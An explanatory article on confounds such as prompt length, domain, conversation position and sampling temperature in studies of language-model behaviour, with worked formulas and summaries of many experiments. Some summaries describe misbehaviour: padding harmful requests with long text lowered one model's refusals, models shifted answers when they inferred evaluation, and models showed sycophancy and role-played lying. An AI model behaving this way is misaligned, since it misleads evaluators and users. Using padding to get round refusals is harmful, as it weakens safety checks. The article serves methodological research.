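# Confounds in measuring model behaviour: prompt length, domain, conversation position and sampling temperature

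## What a confound is in a test of model behaviour

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it computes the probability of every possible next token. Researchers study these models much as psychologists study people. They send prompts, collect the replies and count how often something happens, such as a refusal, an error or a particular moral judgement. Many of their findings are comparisons. For example, a model refuses more often under one kind of prompt than another, and the researcher concludes that the difference between the prompts caused the extra refusals.

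A confound is a property that nobody set out to study but that affects the output and differs between the compared conditions, so its effect looks like the effect of the property under study. Prompt length, domain (the subject matter, such as medicine, coding or law), position in the conversation and sampling temperature can all change what a model writes, and all four can easily differ between conditions without anyone noticing.

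### How a comparison is made

The researcher writes two sets of prompts, called conditions, which should differ in only one property, the variable of interest. The model answers each prompt, often several times, because the same prompt can produce different replies. A person, a keyword rule or a second model then scores every reply, for example as a refusal or not. The share of refusals is the rate for that condition, and the finding is the difference between the two rates.

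Besides the wording of the prompt, the question's position in the conversation and the sampling temperature also matter. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. At each new turn, the model's input also includes the history, which is all the earlier messages, so a question at turn six follows five turns of other text. Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities from which the software draws the next token. Setting it to 0 requests greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token.

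Some researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect a property from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) instead of scoring its replies. Confounds can affect probes too. If all the test prompts in the training data are short, a probe meant to detect tests may detect short prompts instead.

Hermann, Hu and Mozer distinguish fixed, random and constant factors in *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, a tutorial at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. Fixed factors are the ones whose specific values the experimenter wants to compare. Random factors, such as the prompts in a sample, come from a large set over which the result should generalise. Constant factors are those about which the experimenter wants no conclusion, so they have to match across conditions. A confound arises when a factor that should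 have been constant varies with a fixed one. In one of their examples, teacher X works in school A and teacher Y in school B. In another, an engineer trains Llama 3 on one dataset and Mistral on another, so nobody can tell whether the dataset or the model caused a difference in results.

An invented study has the problem four times over. A researcher wants to know whether a model refuses more when a prompt is worded as a test, and obtains these (invented) results:

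| | Prompts worded as tests | Prompts worded as ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 45% | 9% |
| Prompt length | short | long |
| Domain | chemistry | coding |
| Position | first turn | turn six |
| Temperature | 0 | 1 |

The gap is 36 percentage points, and the wording is only one of five things that could have produced it.

### Confounds, noise and mediators

Length, domain, position and temperature are nuisance variables in this study because they may affect refusals but are not what the researcher is studying. A nuisance variable becomes a confound when its distribution differs between the conditions being compared. For example, domain might raise refusals on some prompts and lower them on others, but if both sets of prompts had the same mixture of chemistry and coding, it would affect both conditions equally.

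Noise is the random variation in a result that comes from using a finite sample of prompts and replies. A larger sample reduces noise but does not reduce a confound. If each rate in the invented study came from 200 independent replies, the standard error of the difference between rates, which measures how far chance typically moves it, would be about 4 percentage points. With 20,000 replies per condition, the standard error would fall to 0.4 points, but the researcher would still be estimating the combined effect of wording, length, domain, position and temperature.

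Good design can also reduce noise without more data. Hermann and colleagues give an example of two invented models with mean accuracies of 51 and 41 over five runs each. When the runs are unrelated, a standard significance test gives p = 0.53, which is no evidence of a difference. They then rearrange the same ten figures so that each run of one model is matched with a run of the other on the same data split. The first model now leads by 5 to 15 points in every pair, and p falls to 0.003. But a low p-value only makes chance an unlikely explanation of the gap. If the models differ in several properties, it does not show which one is responsible.

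A mediator is harder to tell from a confound, because both affect the output and both differ between the conditions. But a mediator is a step on the path by which the variable of interest has its effect, so holding it constant removes part of the effect under study. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026), a study of models that write code, compares prompts with and without the instruction to think step by step. Its listed threats to validity include the extra prompt length and the particular trigger phrase, either of which could affect performance apart from any reasoning. The reasoning that the model writes before its answer would be a mediator, because the instruction is supposed to work through that text. Cutting it to make the two conditions equally long would also reduce the effect.

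Whether a property is a mediator or a confound can depend on the research question. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches, each in a fresh session, and varied the number of questions per batch. As the batch grew from 1 question to 20, GPT-4's answers moved towards the socially desirable end of every trait, by 1.20 human standard deviations on average. Salecha and colleagues attribute this shift to the model inferring that it is being evaluated. They found that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey with over 90% accuracy from as few as five questions.

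A bigger batch of questions also makes the prompt longer. If the goal is only to measure how batch size affects the scores, this needs no correction, because recognition of the survey and prompt length are both ways that batch size can affect them. Salecha and colleagues ask whether apparent evaluation shifts the scores, and for that question length is a confound, since it rises together with recognition and could shift the scores by itself. When the prompt stated that the questions came from a personality survey, GPT-4's answers to single questions shifted about as far as they did with five questions at a time. The statement adds little text, so length is a poor explanation of that shift, but it could still account for some of the further movement between five questions and twenty.

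### Internal validity in the dual-validity framework

Psychologists have long treated this problem as one of internal validity, which concerns whether an observed change comes from the experimenter's manipulation or from something that varied alongside it. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review first posted in 2025, applies the idea to language models as one half of a "dual-validity framework". That half draws on the theory of causal inference and concerns what readers can conclude from a study. The other half draws on psychometrics and concerns what a score means, for instance whether a model's answers to an anxiety questionnaire measure anything like anxiety. Lin argues that research on models needs both halves because the same reply often serves as the measurement and as the outcome of the experiment.

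Causal claims require three other kinds of validity besides internal validity. The finding should generalise to other models and prompts (external validity), the manipulation should vary the cause it is meant to vary (construct validity), and the statistics should fit the data (statistical conclusion validity). The last requirement concerns noise, and Lin warns against treating 1,000 replies from one model as 1,000 independent participants because this makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

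One of the four sources of confounding that Lin lists under internal validity is a sampling setting that varies with the manipulation. If a researcher runs two framings of a question at two temperatures, the effect of framing can't be separated from the effect of temperature. Lin notes that a cultural difference significant at a temperature of 0.7 may vanish at 0. The warning is sound, but the studies cited beside it are not examples of the fault. Salecha and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1.2 to check that their result survived. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, raised the temperature to see whether this would make a population of simulated people more diverse, and by their account Wang and colleagues had tried several temperatures for a similar reason. Miotto and colleagues, whose work the survey *Challenges and Applications of Large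 Language Models* (2023) summarises, varied it to see how GPT-3's personality scores would change. All four groups varied temperature deliberately, to study its effect or to check a result. It would have been a confound only if it had changed along with something else without being noted.

Prompt language was a confound in Li and Qi's 2025 study of cultural psychology, which prompted the model in Chinese when it played Chinese subjects and in English when it played Americans. Any difference between the two groups could come from the simulated culture or from the language of the prompt, so Lin proposes running each identity in each language. Lin treats prompt length as the same kind of problem, because when one condition has longer prompts, a difference in the output may reflect the extra length instead of the treatment.

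The remaining two sources are unannounced updates to the model between rounds of data collection and the model's inferences about details the prompt leaves out, which Lin takes from Gui and Toubia. When Gui and Toubia told a model that a product cost $8 instead of $5, the model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too. The simulated demand curve implausibly rose with price at first. The two prompts differ only in the product's price, so matching their text can't remove this confound. Stating competitors' prices in the prompt distorts the results in another way, by making those prices artificially prominent. Gui and Toubia got plausible curves by telling the model what the experiment was varying.

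For ordinary cases, Lin's companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), recommends holding temperature constant or varying it systematically as a separate factor. It also recommends limiting session length or resetting the context between conditions.

### The bias formula and interactions

If the effects simply add up, the damage that confounds do has an exact expression:

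D = τ + Σₖ βₖ (Aₖ − Bₖ)

The observed difference between conditions A and B (D) equals the true effect of the variable of interest (τ) plus, for each nuisance variable k, the change in the output per unit of that variable (βₖ) multiplied by the difference between its means in the two conditions (Aₖ − Bₖ). Hong, Aaby and colleagues (2017), in *Propensity score-based estimators with multiple error-prone covariates*, call the sum of the nuisance terms the "total confounding" and derive it for linear relationships between the variables and the outcome. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) treats the same quantity as omitted-variable bias.

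Each term is a product, so it disappears if either part is zero. The researcher usually cannot control βₖ and may not know it, so making Aₖ and Bₖ equal is safer than guessing βₖ. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* reports the results of a Spanish personality test run 100 times at each of several temperatures. Between temperature 0 and 0.5, GPT-4o's mean extraversion score rose from 0.26 to 3.41, while GPT-4's went from 3.47 to 3.50. A study that ran one condition at 0 and the other at 0.5 would have a bias of more than three points on GPT-4o and almost none on GPT-4. The GPT-4o figure also does not transfer to other questionnaires. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* used a different inventory on GPT-4o and two other models, and there temperature affected the spread of the scores but left the means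 largely unchanged.

The terms can also have opposite signs, and Hong and colleagues point out that the biases from two variables may then cancel. A study with two confounds can therefore get the right answer by luck, and correcting for only one of them can make the estimate worse.

Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2023), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, collected data that show the formula at work, and also where it fails. They had GPT-4 play an American or a South Korean adult and fill in a short personality inventory in English or in Korean, with all four combinations. Subtracting their mean scores gives the gap a researcher would see if language varied with nationality, as in Li and Qi's study, and the gap when language stays fixed:

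| Trait | American in English minus Korean in Korean | American minus Korean, both in English | American minus Korean, both in Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Extraversion | 0.44 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Agreeableness | 0.74 | 0.29 | −0.12 |

For conscientiousness, the formula holds to two decimal places, with 0.14 coming from nationality and 0.86 from the language of the inventory, including any changes made in the Korean adaptation. For extraversion, the confound has the opposite effect and hides more than half of the nationality gap.

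Agreeableness does not fit this pattern, because the simulated American scores higher than the simulated Korean in English but slightly lower in Korean, and the interval around the second difference excludes zero. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, so there is no single τ to recover. Unlike a confound, which is a flaw that a better design removes, an interaction is a property of the model and remains after every condition is balanced. The researcher therefore has to report the effect separately for each language. Refusal rates are prone to interactions for a simple arithmetical reason, which is that they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. For example, a domain that adds 40 points to a refusal rate of 20% cannot add 40 points to a rate of 80%.

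Even if the effects simply add together, the hypothetical study gives the researcher only one equation, 36 = τ + four products, in which τ and all four effects are unknown. The wording of the prompts may account for all 36 points or none of them, or for more than 36 if the confounds on balance lowered refusals in the test condition.

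## How prompt length changes what a model does

The effect of prompt length on a model's output depends on what makes the prompt longer. Researchers have proposed four mechanisms. Added tokens take some of the model's attention away from the relevant passage. Added text that resembles this passage competes with it directly. Padding can also put more distance between the passage and the question than was usual in training. Models that write out their reasoning tend to write less of it when the prompt is long.

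### How attention is divided among tokens

Attention is the operation by which a language model draws on earlier text when it computes the next token. Each layer of the model contains several attention heads, and each head computes a score for every earlier token, which is higher the better that token matches what the head is looking up. A function called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The head then averages the information stored at all the tokens, weighted by their shares. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share of the relevant token as

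a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

where s* is the score of the relevant token and the sⱼ are the scores of all the others. Suppose that the relevant token scores 8 and each filler token scores 0. Since exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(0) is 1, the shares are easy to work out:

| Other tokens in the prompt | Share of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 filler tokens scoring 0 | 2,981 / 3,981 = 75% |
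| 10,000 filler tokens scoring 0 | 2,981 / 12,981 = 23% |
| One rival token scoring 8 | 2,981 / 5,962 = 50% |

A single rival, meaning a passage that looks like the right one, takes as much attention as 2,981 filler tokens. The formula therefore supports two explanations for why long prompts cause errors, which are that the amount of filler dilutes attention and that a few rivals do the damage.

How much the filler dilutes attention also depends on its score. If each filler token scored −4 instead of 0, the relevant token would still get 94% of the attention with 10,000 filler tokens in the prompt. A model that scores irrelevant text low enough could therefore read a very long prompt with little dilution, but only measurement can show whether real models do this.

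The third mechanism is unfamiliar distance. A model's computation depends on how far apart two tokens are, and in training texts a question rarely comes tens of thousands of tokens after the fact needed to answer it. An attention head that works well over short distances may work badly over such a gap, even if the filler in between receives no attention.

### The dispute over length alone

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove every cause of error except length. They took short problems, split each into the facts and the question, and inserted padding between the two. They used three standard benchmarks: GSM8K (mathematical word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and HumanEval (programming exercises). The fourth task, VarSum, is their own. Its prompt lists the values of 50 variables and asks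 for the sum of three of them.

They used three kinds of padding on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One was a set of unrelated essays and another was whitespace. The third was masked tokens, which the software hides from the model's attention while still counting their positions. With masking, the model sees the same text as in the short prompt, but the facts are further from the question. These are the changes in Llama's accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of padding:

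| Task | Accuracy without padding | Essays | Whitespace | Masked tokens | Whitespace before the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 96–97% | −85 | −48 | −50 | −20 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | −12 | −7 | −20 | −7 |
| MMLU | 63% | −24 | −20 | −21 | −19 |
| HumanEval | 57% | −48 | −32 | −50 | −18 |

In the last column, the padding comes before the facts, so the distance between the facts and the question does not change. Mistral also lost accuracy on every task with every kind of padding. With masked tokens, for example, it lost 34 points on VarSum and 8 on HumanEval.

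To check that Llama and Mistral could still find the facts, Du and colleagues asked them in a separate run to copy out the facts and the question word for word. Llama copied them exactly for 97% of the MMLU problems, both without padding and with 30,000 tokens of essays, but the padding reduced its accuracy in answering the problems from 63% to 39%. Du and colleagues conclude that length does harm even when the model can retrieve everything it needs. The check is less convincing in some other cases, since exact copying fell by 17 points for Llama on VarSum and by 29 points for Mistral on MMLU. Also, a model that can copy a passage when asked may still fail to use it when solving a problem.

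A remedy they tested fits this second objection. Mistral first recited the relevant facts, then solved the problem from a new, short prompt containing only the recitation. With 26,250 tokens of essays as padding, this raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. Reciting also helped without padding (from 70.6% to 76.2%), so shortening the prompt accounts for most of the gain but perhaps not all of it.

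Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o still solved every VarSum problem and lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. The exception was a Claude model, which fell from 82% to 15% on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of its replies probably were not valid choices. If so, the padding affected whether the model answered in the required form, and the score does not measure how much it affected the model's ability to solve the problems.

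Liu disputes that masking isolates length. In this study, a model must retrieve one fact, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", from a prompt that ends by asking for the code. Liu kept the prompt's length and the fact's position the same and changed only the surrounding text. This text was either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing filler (statements in the same form as the fact, some of which gave a different code for the river). In another condition, Liu masked the neutral filler, as Du and colleagues had done.

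At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B retrieved the code 96% to 99% of the time with visible neutral filler. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%, a loss of 46 points for the random numbers. Liu attributes this loss to the long gap that masking leaves in the token positions, which the model never encountered in training, and not to the length of the prompt. With competing filler, accuracy was between 11% and 21% at all lengths from 8,000 tokens up.

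Some of Du and colleagues' results fit this explanation. If masking removed the remaining distraction, it should do no more harm than whitespace. But Llama lost more with masked tokens than with whitespace on all four tasks. The difference was large on GSM8K (20 points with masking, 7 with whitespace) and HumanEval (50 and 32). Mistral lost more with masked tokens only on VarSum. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

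The position gap can't explain the losses when whitespace came before the facts, because the facts were still next to the question. But whitespace may itself lower accuracy. Liu found that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of MMLU questions correctly without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. Whitespace had no such effect at 2,000 tokens. A researcher who pads prompts with long runs of spaces may therefore be measuring the model's response to unusual text.

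Even in short prompts, statements that gave the river another code had a large effect. At 2,048 tokens, Liu measured the loss as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the probability of the right answer falls, in nats. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the mean loss was 0.03 nats with no such statement, 1.37 with one (which cuts the probability to about a quarter) and 3.45 with six or more. Statements about other things, such as the code of a different noun, made little difference.

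Liu also measured a*, the share of attention that reached the fact, in 126,473 trials on five models. The logarithm of 1/a* explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss across models, while the logarithm of prompt length explained 2% to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until a* fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. This fits the idea that competition works by drawing attention away from the fact, but Liu did not intervene on attention, so the evidence is correlational.

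The finding that length itself barely reduces accuracy comes from one synthetic retrieval task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B was tested with neutral filler at lengths up to 32,000 tokens, and one of the other models, OLMo-2-1B, already lost some accuracy at 2,048. Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU with up to 30,000 tokens and found losses of 11 to 18 points, but did not test visible neutral text beyond about 4,000. Those losses could therefore come from the gap, length or both. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning even if it hardly affects retrieval.

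The disagreement is mostly about reasoning tasks, and for those the essays Du and colleagues used matter more than the masking. The essays were ordinary visible prose unrelated to the problems, and adding them lowered Llama's MMLU score by 24 points. Whether that drop is an effect of length or of distraction depends on whether unrelated prose counts as neutral. Either way, that model would have different error rates in two conditions that differ by 30,000 tokens of unrelated prose.

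A longer prompt can produce more accurate answers. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a single-author preprint, Eliav (2026) gave models the same invented encyclopedia in several layouts and asked them for facts from it. At one encyclopedia size, the plain-text version took about 94,000 tokens and the table version about 128,000. Claude Haiku answered 38% of the questions correctly from the plain text and 87% from the table, so the layout mattered more than the 34,000 extra tokens.

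### Shorter reasoning in longer prompts

Reasoning models write out their working, often thousands of tokens of it, before they answer. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, compared how much working five such models produced for the same problems in different contexts. In one condition, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays came before the problem, with a label marking them as old data. These are the results on IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems:

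| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | With Shakespeare | Change | Accuracy, alone → with Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | −51% | 73.8% → 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | −43% | 74.5% → 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | −32% | 72.7% → 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | −21% | 74.8% → 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | −14% | 82.8% → 80.3% |

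The models that cut their reasoning most also lost the most accuracy here, but this did not hold everywhere. The largest cut in the study was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the question followed an unrelated exchange. Its accuracy barely changed (89.6% to 88.7%). On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote 66% fewer reasoning tokens after the Shakespeare text, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. The researchers also ran selected olympiad problems 50 times each and found accuracy losses mainly on the medium and hard ones. Much of the reasoning on easy problems may be unnecessary.

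On a set of easier mathematics problems, adding only a few hundred tokens to the prompt shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer padding shortened it by about 50%. A difference of a few hundred tokens between two conditions is easy to overlook. The subject of the padding mattered little, since mathematical lemmas and proofs shortened the reasoning slightly more than Shakespeare did and left accuracy about the same.

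Most of the missing text was checking that the model would otherwise have done after its first candidate answer. In Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the part before that answer was 12% shorter with padding, and the part after it was 36% shorter. Rodionov and colleagues tested whether the context itself caused this by removing the last 64 tokens of almost finished reasoning and having the model rewrite them with different amounts of padding in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens in 21% of cases without padding, 26% with 128 tokens of padding and 46% with 16,000. Since the reasoning up to that point was identical, the difference came from the padding. The model also gave the same reasoning its highest confidence rating more often when the prompt contained padding.

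Longer prompts probably reduce accuracy by shortening models' reasoning, but not only in that way. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with irrelevant text, after which adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare hardly shortened its reasoning (from 2,869 tokens to 2,806). Its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%. Asking models to reason as thoroughly as possible did not stop irrelevant text from shortening their reasoning. With this instruction, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more reasoning both with and without the added text, so the added text still cut its reasoning by half.

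### Why longer problems may also be harder

In the experiments above, researchers added text to fixed problems, so any difference had to come from the added text. Comparing short problems with long ones is much weaker evidence. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, made such a comparison with 607 original mathematics problems, each of which five models attempted five times. They fitted a mixed-effects regression, which estimates an overall trend while letting each model have its own baseline and its own slope:

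xᵢₘ = β₀ + β₁Lᵢ + uₘ + vₘLᵢ + εᵢₘ

Here xᵢₘ is the fraction of attempts at problem i that model m failed, and Lᵢ is the logarithm of one plus the number of words in the problem. uₘ and vₘ are the model's deviations from the average baseline and slope, and εᵢₘ is the remaining error. The estimate of β₁ was 0.118 (standard error 0.037). If the logarithm is natural, doubling the length of a problem is associated with a rise of about 8 percentage points in the failure rate. The five models had nearly the same slope.

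The regression does not show that the extra words cause the failures. A problem with more conditions and objects takes more words to state and may also take more steps to solve. Difficulty would then raise both length and the failure rate, so the two would be correlated even if length itself had no effect.

Cabrera and colleagues also fitted the same regression to the length of the human-written solution, which the models never saw, and found a slope of 0.137. The rank correlation with failure was slightly higher for solution length (0.32) than for prompt length (0.28). Solution length can't have affected the models, so its correlation with failure must come from something else, most plausibly the difficulty of the problem. The same could be true of some or all of the correlation with prompt length. Cabrera and colleagues call their results descriptive and recommend treating length as a potential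 confounder.

The size of the problems also makes a pure length effect less likely. The paper's sample problem has about 60 words, so doubling it would add far less text than most of the padding experiments did. The standard error may also be too small, because the regression has no term for the individual problem and so treats five models' results on one problem as independent evidence. Separating length from difficulty requires lengthening the same problem without changing the question, using the matching procedures in the next section.

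### Refusals, agreement and stated preferences

There is much less evidence about refusals than about accuracy, but what exists shows large effects. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a model can use simulated tools such as web search. With random tokens after the request, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most requests at every length tested.

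A length difference could therefore create a false rise in refusals on one model and a false fall on another. The refusal rate on GPT-4.1-nano also did not follow a steady trend, since it was lower at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000. The study used 44 basic tasks. If there was one reply per task, a rate of 40% has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 35 points.

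The refusals are harder to interpret because the padding also made the models worse at harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on these fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero. A model this impaired may stop refusing without becoming more likely to comply with a harmful request. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the added refusals, and they could not rule out filters applied by the companies that hosted the models. Because random tokens are unusual text, these results also provide little evidence about the effect of a modest difference in length between two ordinary prompts.

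A long prompt can also produce replies that look like refusals but have nothing to do with safety. Eliav asked about false statements, such as whether a star was 500 thousand kilometres wide when the encyclopedia in the prompt gave 412 thousand. As the encyclopedia grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, the share of questions that Claude Haiku declined to answer rose from 0% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 5's share rose from 15% to 79% between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens. A keyword rule that counts phrases such as "insufficient information" as refusals would record a large increase. But Eliav lengthened the prompt by adding more entries of the same kind, so the number of competing entries grew with length, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

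Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, hardly changed in the same experiment. The models accepted the false statement in at most 8.3% of replies for any combination of model, layout and length. *The Behavioral Ratchet* (2026), a preprint by Prasad, covers 80,433 trials on six models. According to Eliav's summary, the length of the earlier conversation reliably affected sycophancy only in the smaller models, and its content mattered considerably more than its length.

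Two other studies also suggest that content matters. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models tend to agree with the user more when the prompt includes earlier interactions or a profile of the user, although this varies by model. Adding this context changes both the length and the content of the prompt. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the two effects. Across 14 models, a matching user profile placed directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, but a long analytical conversation with no personal content lowered it slightly. If length alone caused the increase, the long conversation should have raised agreement too.

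None of these studies measured stated preferences, such as which of two tasks a model says it would rather do. The closest result comes from Salecha and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's personality scores shifted when it was given questions in larger batches. Prompt length explains at most part of that shift.

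## Matching prompt length between conditions

A researcher can match prompt length by rewriting prompts, by selecting prompts of similar length, or by recording length and correcting for it in the analysis, but each method changes something besides length.

### Padding and truncation

Padding means adding filler to the shorter prompts until they are as long as the others. It keeps every item in the study and leaves the original wording intact. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used it to check a proposed internal sign of lying. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered questions about 20 geographical facts, once when asked directly and once in a role-play that required a wrong answer. For each run, Nyoma took the model's hidden states, which form a matrix with one row per token, and computed their "residual rank":

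RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

The σ are the singular values of the matrix in descending order, and they measure how much of its content lies along each of its main directions. A high score means a lot of the content lies outside the eight strongest directions.

Length affects this score by construction, because a matrix with L rows has at most L non-zero singular values. A text of eight tokens would score 0, and a longer text can have more non-zero singular values beyond the top eight. The role-play prompts were longer than the direct questions, so they could have scored higher even if lying had no effect.

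Nyoma put repeated "Note:" tokens in front of the direct questions until their token counts matched those of the role-play prompts. This raised the direct questions' mean score from 0.160 to 0.179. The role-play prompts scored 0.238, so the ratio of role-play to direct scores fell from 1.489 to 1.326. The role-play prompt still scored higher for all 20 facts, and Nyoma concludes that the gap is due to deception, not length. But the padding removed about a quarter of the gap (0.019 of 0.078). The abstract describes the separation as identical because it uses statistics that measure only which prompt scores higher, and these were already at their maximum before the padding.

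The filler may also have corrected too little for prompt length. A run of identical tokens probably adds less variety to the hidden states than ordinary instructions of the same length. If so, a padded question could have as many rows as a role-play prompt and still score lower for reasons unrelated to lying.

Padding only the shorter prompts also means that one condition contains filler and the other does not. Padding both conditions to a greater common length reduces this problem, though the amount of filler still differs. The filler should be visible, fairly ordinary text, since long runs of whitespace and masked tokens both lowered accuracy in Liu's tests.

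Truncation shortens the longer prompts instead. It adds no foreign text, but it removes content, which may include the question if the end is cut, or instructions or facts if the beginning is cut. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, needed conversational prompts that came from a test, and took only the opening turn of each item in MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about multi-turn dialogues. The aim was to control style and structure, not length, but the cut still removed the original task, because an opening turn contains no multi-turn dialogue to reason about. Devbunova calls the result an approximation. When extracting the model's activations, Devbunova left the prompts uncut to keep the tasks intact.

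### Selecting prompts of similar length

Selection matches lengths by changing which prompts are in the sample, without editing the prompts. In binned matching, the researcher divides the range of lengths into bins and draws the same number of prompts from each condition in every bin. Devbunova used this method to compare benchmark questions with the opening messages of real users. Before matching, the median length was 248 characters for the benchmark questions and 113 for the user messages. Devbunova set the boundaries of 30 bins at percentiles of the benchmark lengths, so that each bin held about 36 benchmark questions, and drew an equal number of user messages from each bin. This gave 1,076 prompts per group with similar length distributions.

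Matching makes the sample of user messages less typical. Most user messages were much shorter than a benchmark question, so matching favours unusually long ones, and the results may not hold for ordinary messages. Devbunova also matched lengths only in the main comparison. The MuTual openings remained shorter than the benchmark questions, and user messages rewritten in benchmark format were slightly longer. The claim that matching rules out length-based shortcuts is therefore well supported for the comparison used to train the main probe, but less so for the other groups.

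Exact pair matching is stricter. Each prompt is paired with one of nearly the same length from the other condition, and the researcher discards every prompt without a partner. This can eliminate most of the prompts when the two conditions barely overlap in length. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-0.6B to distinguish reasoning problems from factual-recall questions. At first, the reasoning problems were mathematics problems from MATH-500, and the recall questions were short factual questions from PopQA. A classifier that used only the number of tokens told the two sets apart with about 96.5% accuracy, so a probe could have succeeded just by detecting length.

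Exact matching left Nabi with only 20 examples. The probe had 1,024 inputs, and with that many, a linear classifier can almost always separate 20 examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Only held-out examples could show that the probe had learned something, and five-fold cross-validation would leave four for each test. The matched examples are also likely to be unusual, since they are short for mathematics problems or long for factual questions. Longer problems tended to be harder in Cabrera and colleagues' data, so the short mathematics problems may be easier than average.

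Nabi then added the GSM8K and TriviaQA datasets, which brought the pool to 97,477 distinct items, and matched the groups by length in bins ten tokens wide, which left 200 examples per group. The accuracy of the length-only classifier fell to 65%, still above the 50% expected by chance. The width of the bins may be one reason. A bin from 20 to 29 tokens could contain equal numbers of factual questions and mathematics problems, with most of the questions 21 tokens long and most of the problems 29. Narrower bins would reduce this difference in length but discard more data. Training a length-only classifier after matching, as Nabi did, shows how much of the confound remains.

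The probe reached 99.75% accuracy on the matched data, far more than length could now explain. But a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 96%, because mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary even when their lengths match.

### Substitute content of equal length

A researcher can write a meaningful control text that is as long as the treatment text but lacks the property under study, instead of adding filler. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues needed such a control in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), which tested whether instructions about persuasion strategies help a model recognise persuasive arguments. They used pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their minds. One reply in each pair had succeeded. The model analysed each reply in six separate prompts, one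 for each strategy (such as distraction or attacks on reputation), and gave a score from 1 to 10 after each analysis. The reply with the higher average score was the predicted winner.

The strategy prompts were longer than a simple request to assess persuasiveness, so the extra length might have helped. Labruna and colleagues wrote a generic request that was longer than the average strategy prompt, had GPT-5 paraphrase it five times, and averaged the scores from all six versions. The control thus matches the number of prompts as well as their length. These are the percentages of pairs in which each method picked the winner:

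| Model | One short generic prompt | Six long generic prompts | Six strategy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5 | 57.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.2 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 60.7 |
| Gemini-2 | 60.1 | 58.4 | 61.8 |

The strategy prompts did best on every model, which supports Labruna and colleagues' conclusion that length alone does not explain the gain, but the evidence is weaker than the consistent ranking suggests. The test set had 807 pairs, so the lead of 0.12 points on Gemini-1.5 is a single pair. If the two methods' errors were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 2.4 points, and only Gemma's lead of 5.2 points would clearly exceed chance. The true standard error may be smaller because both methods judged the same pairs.

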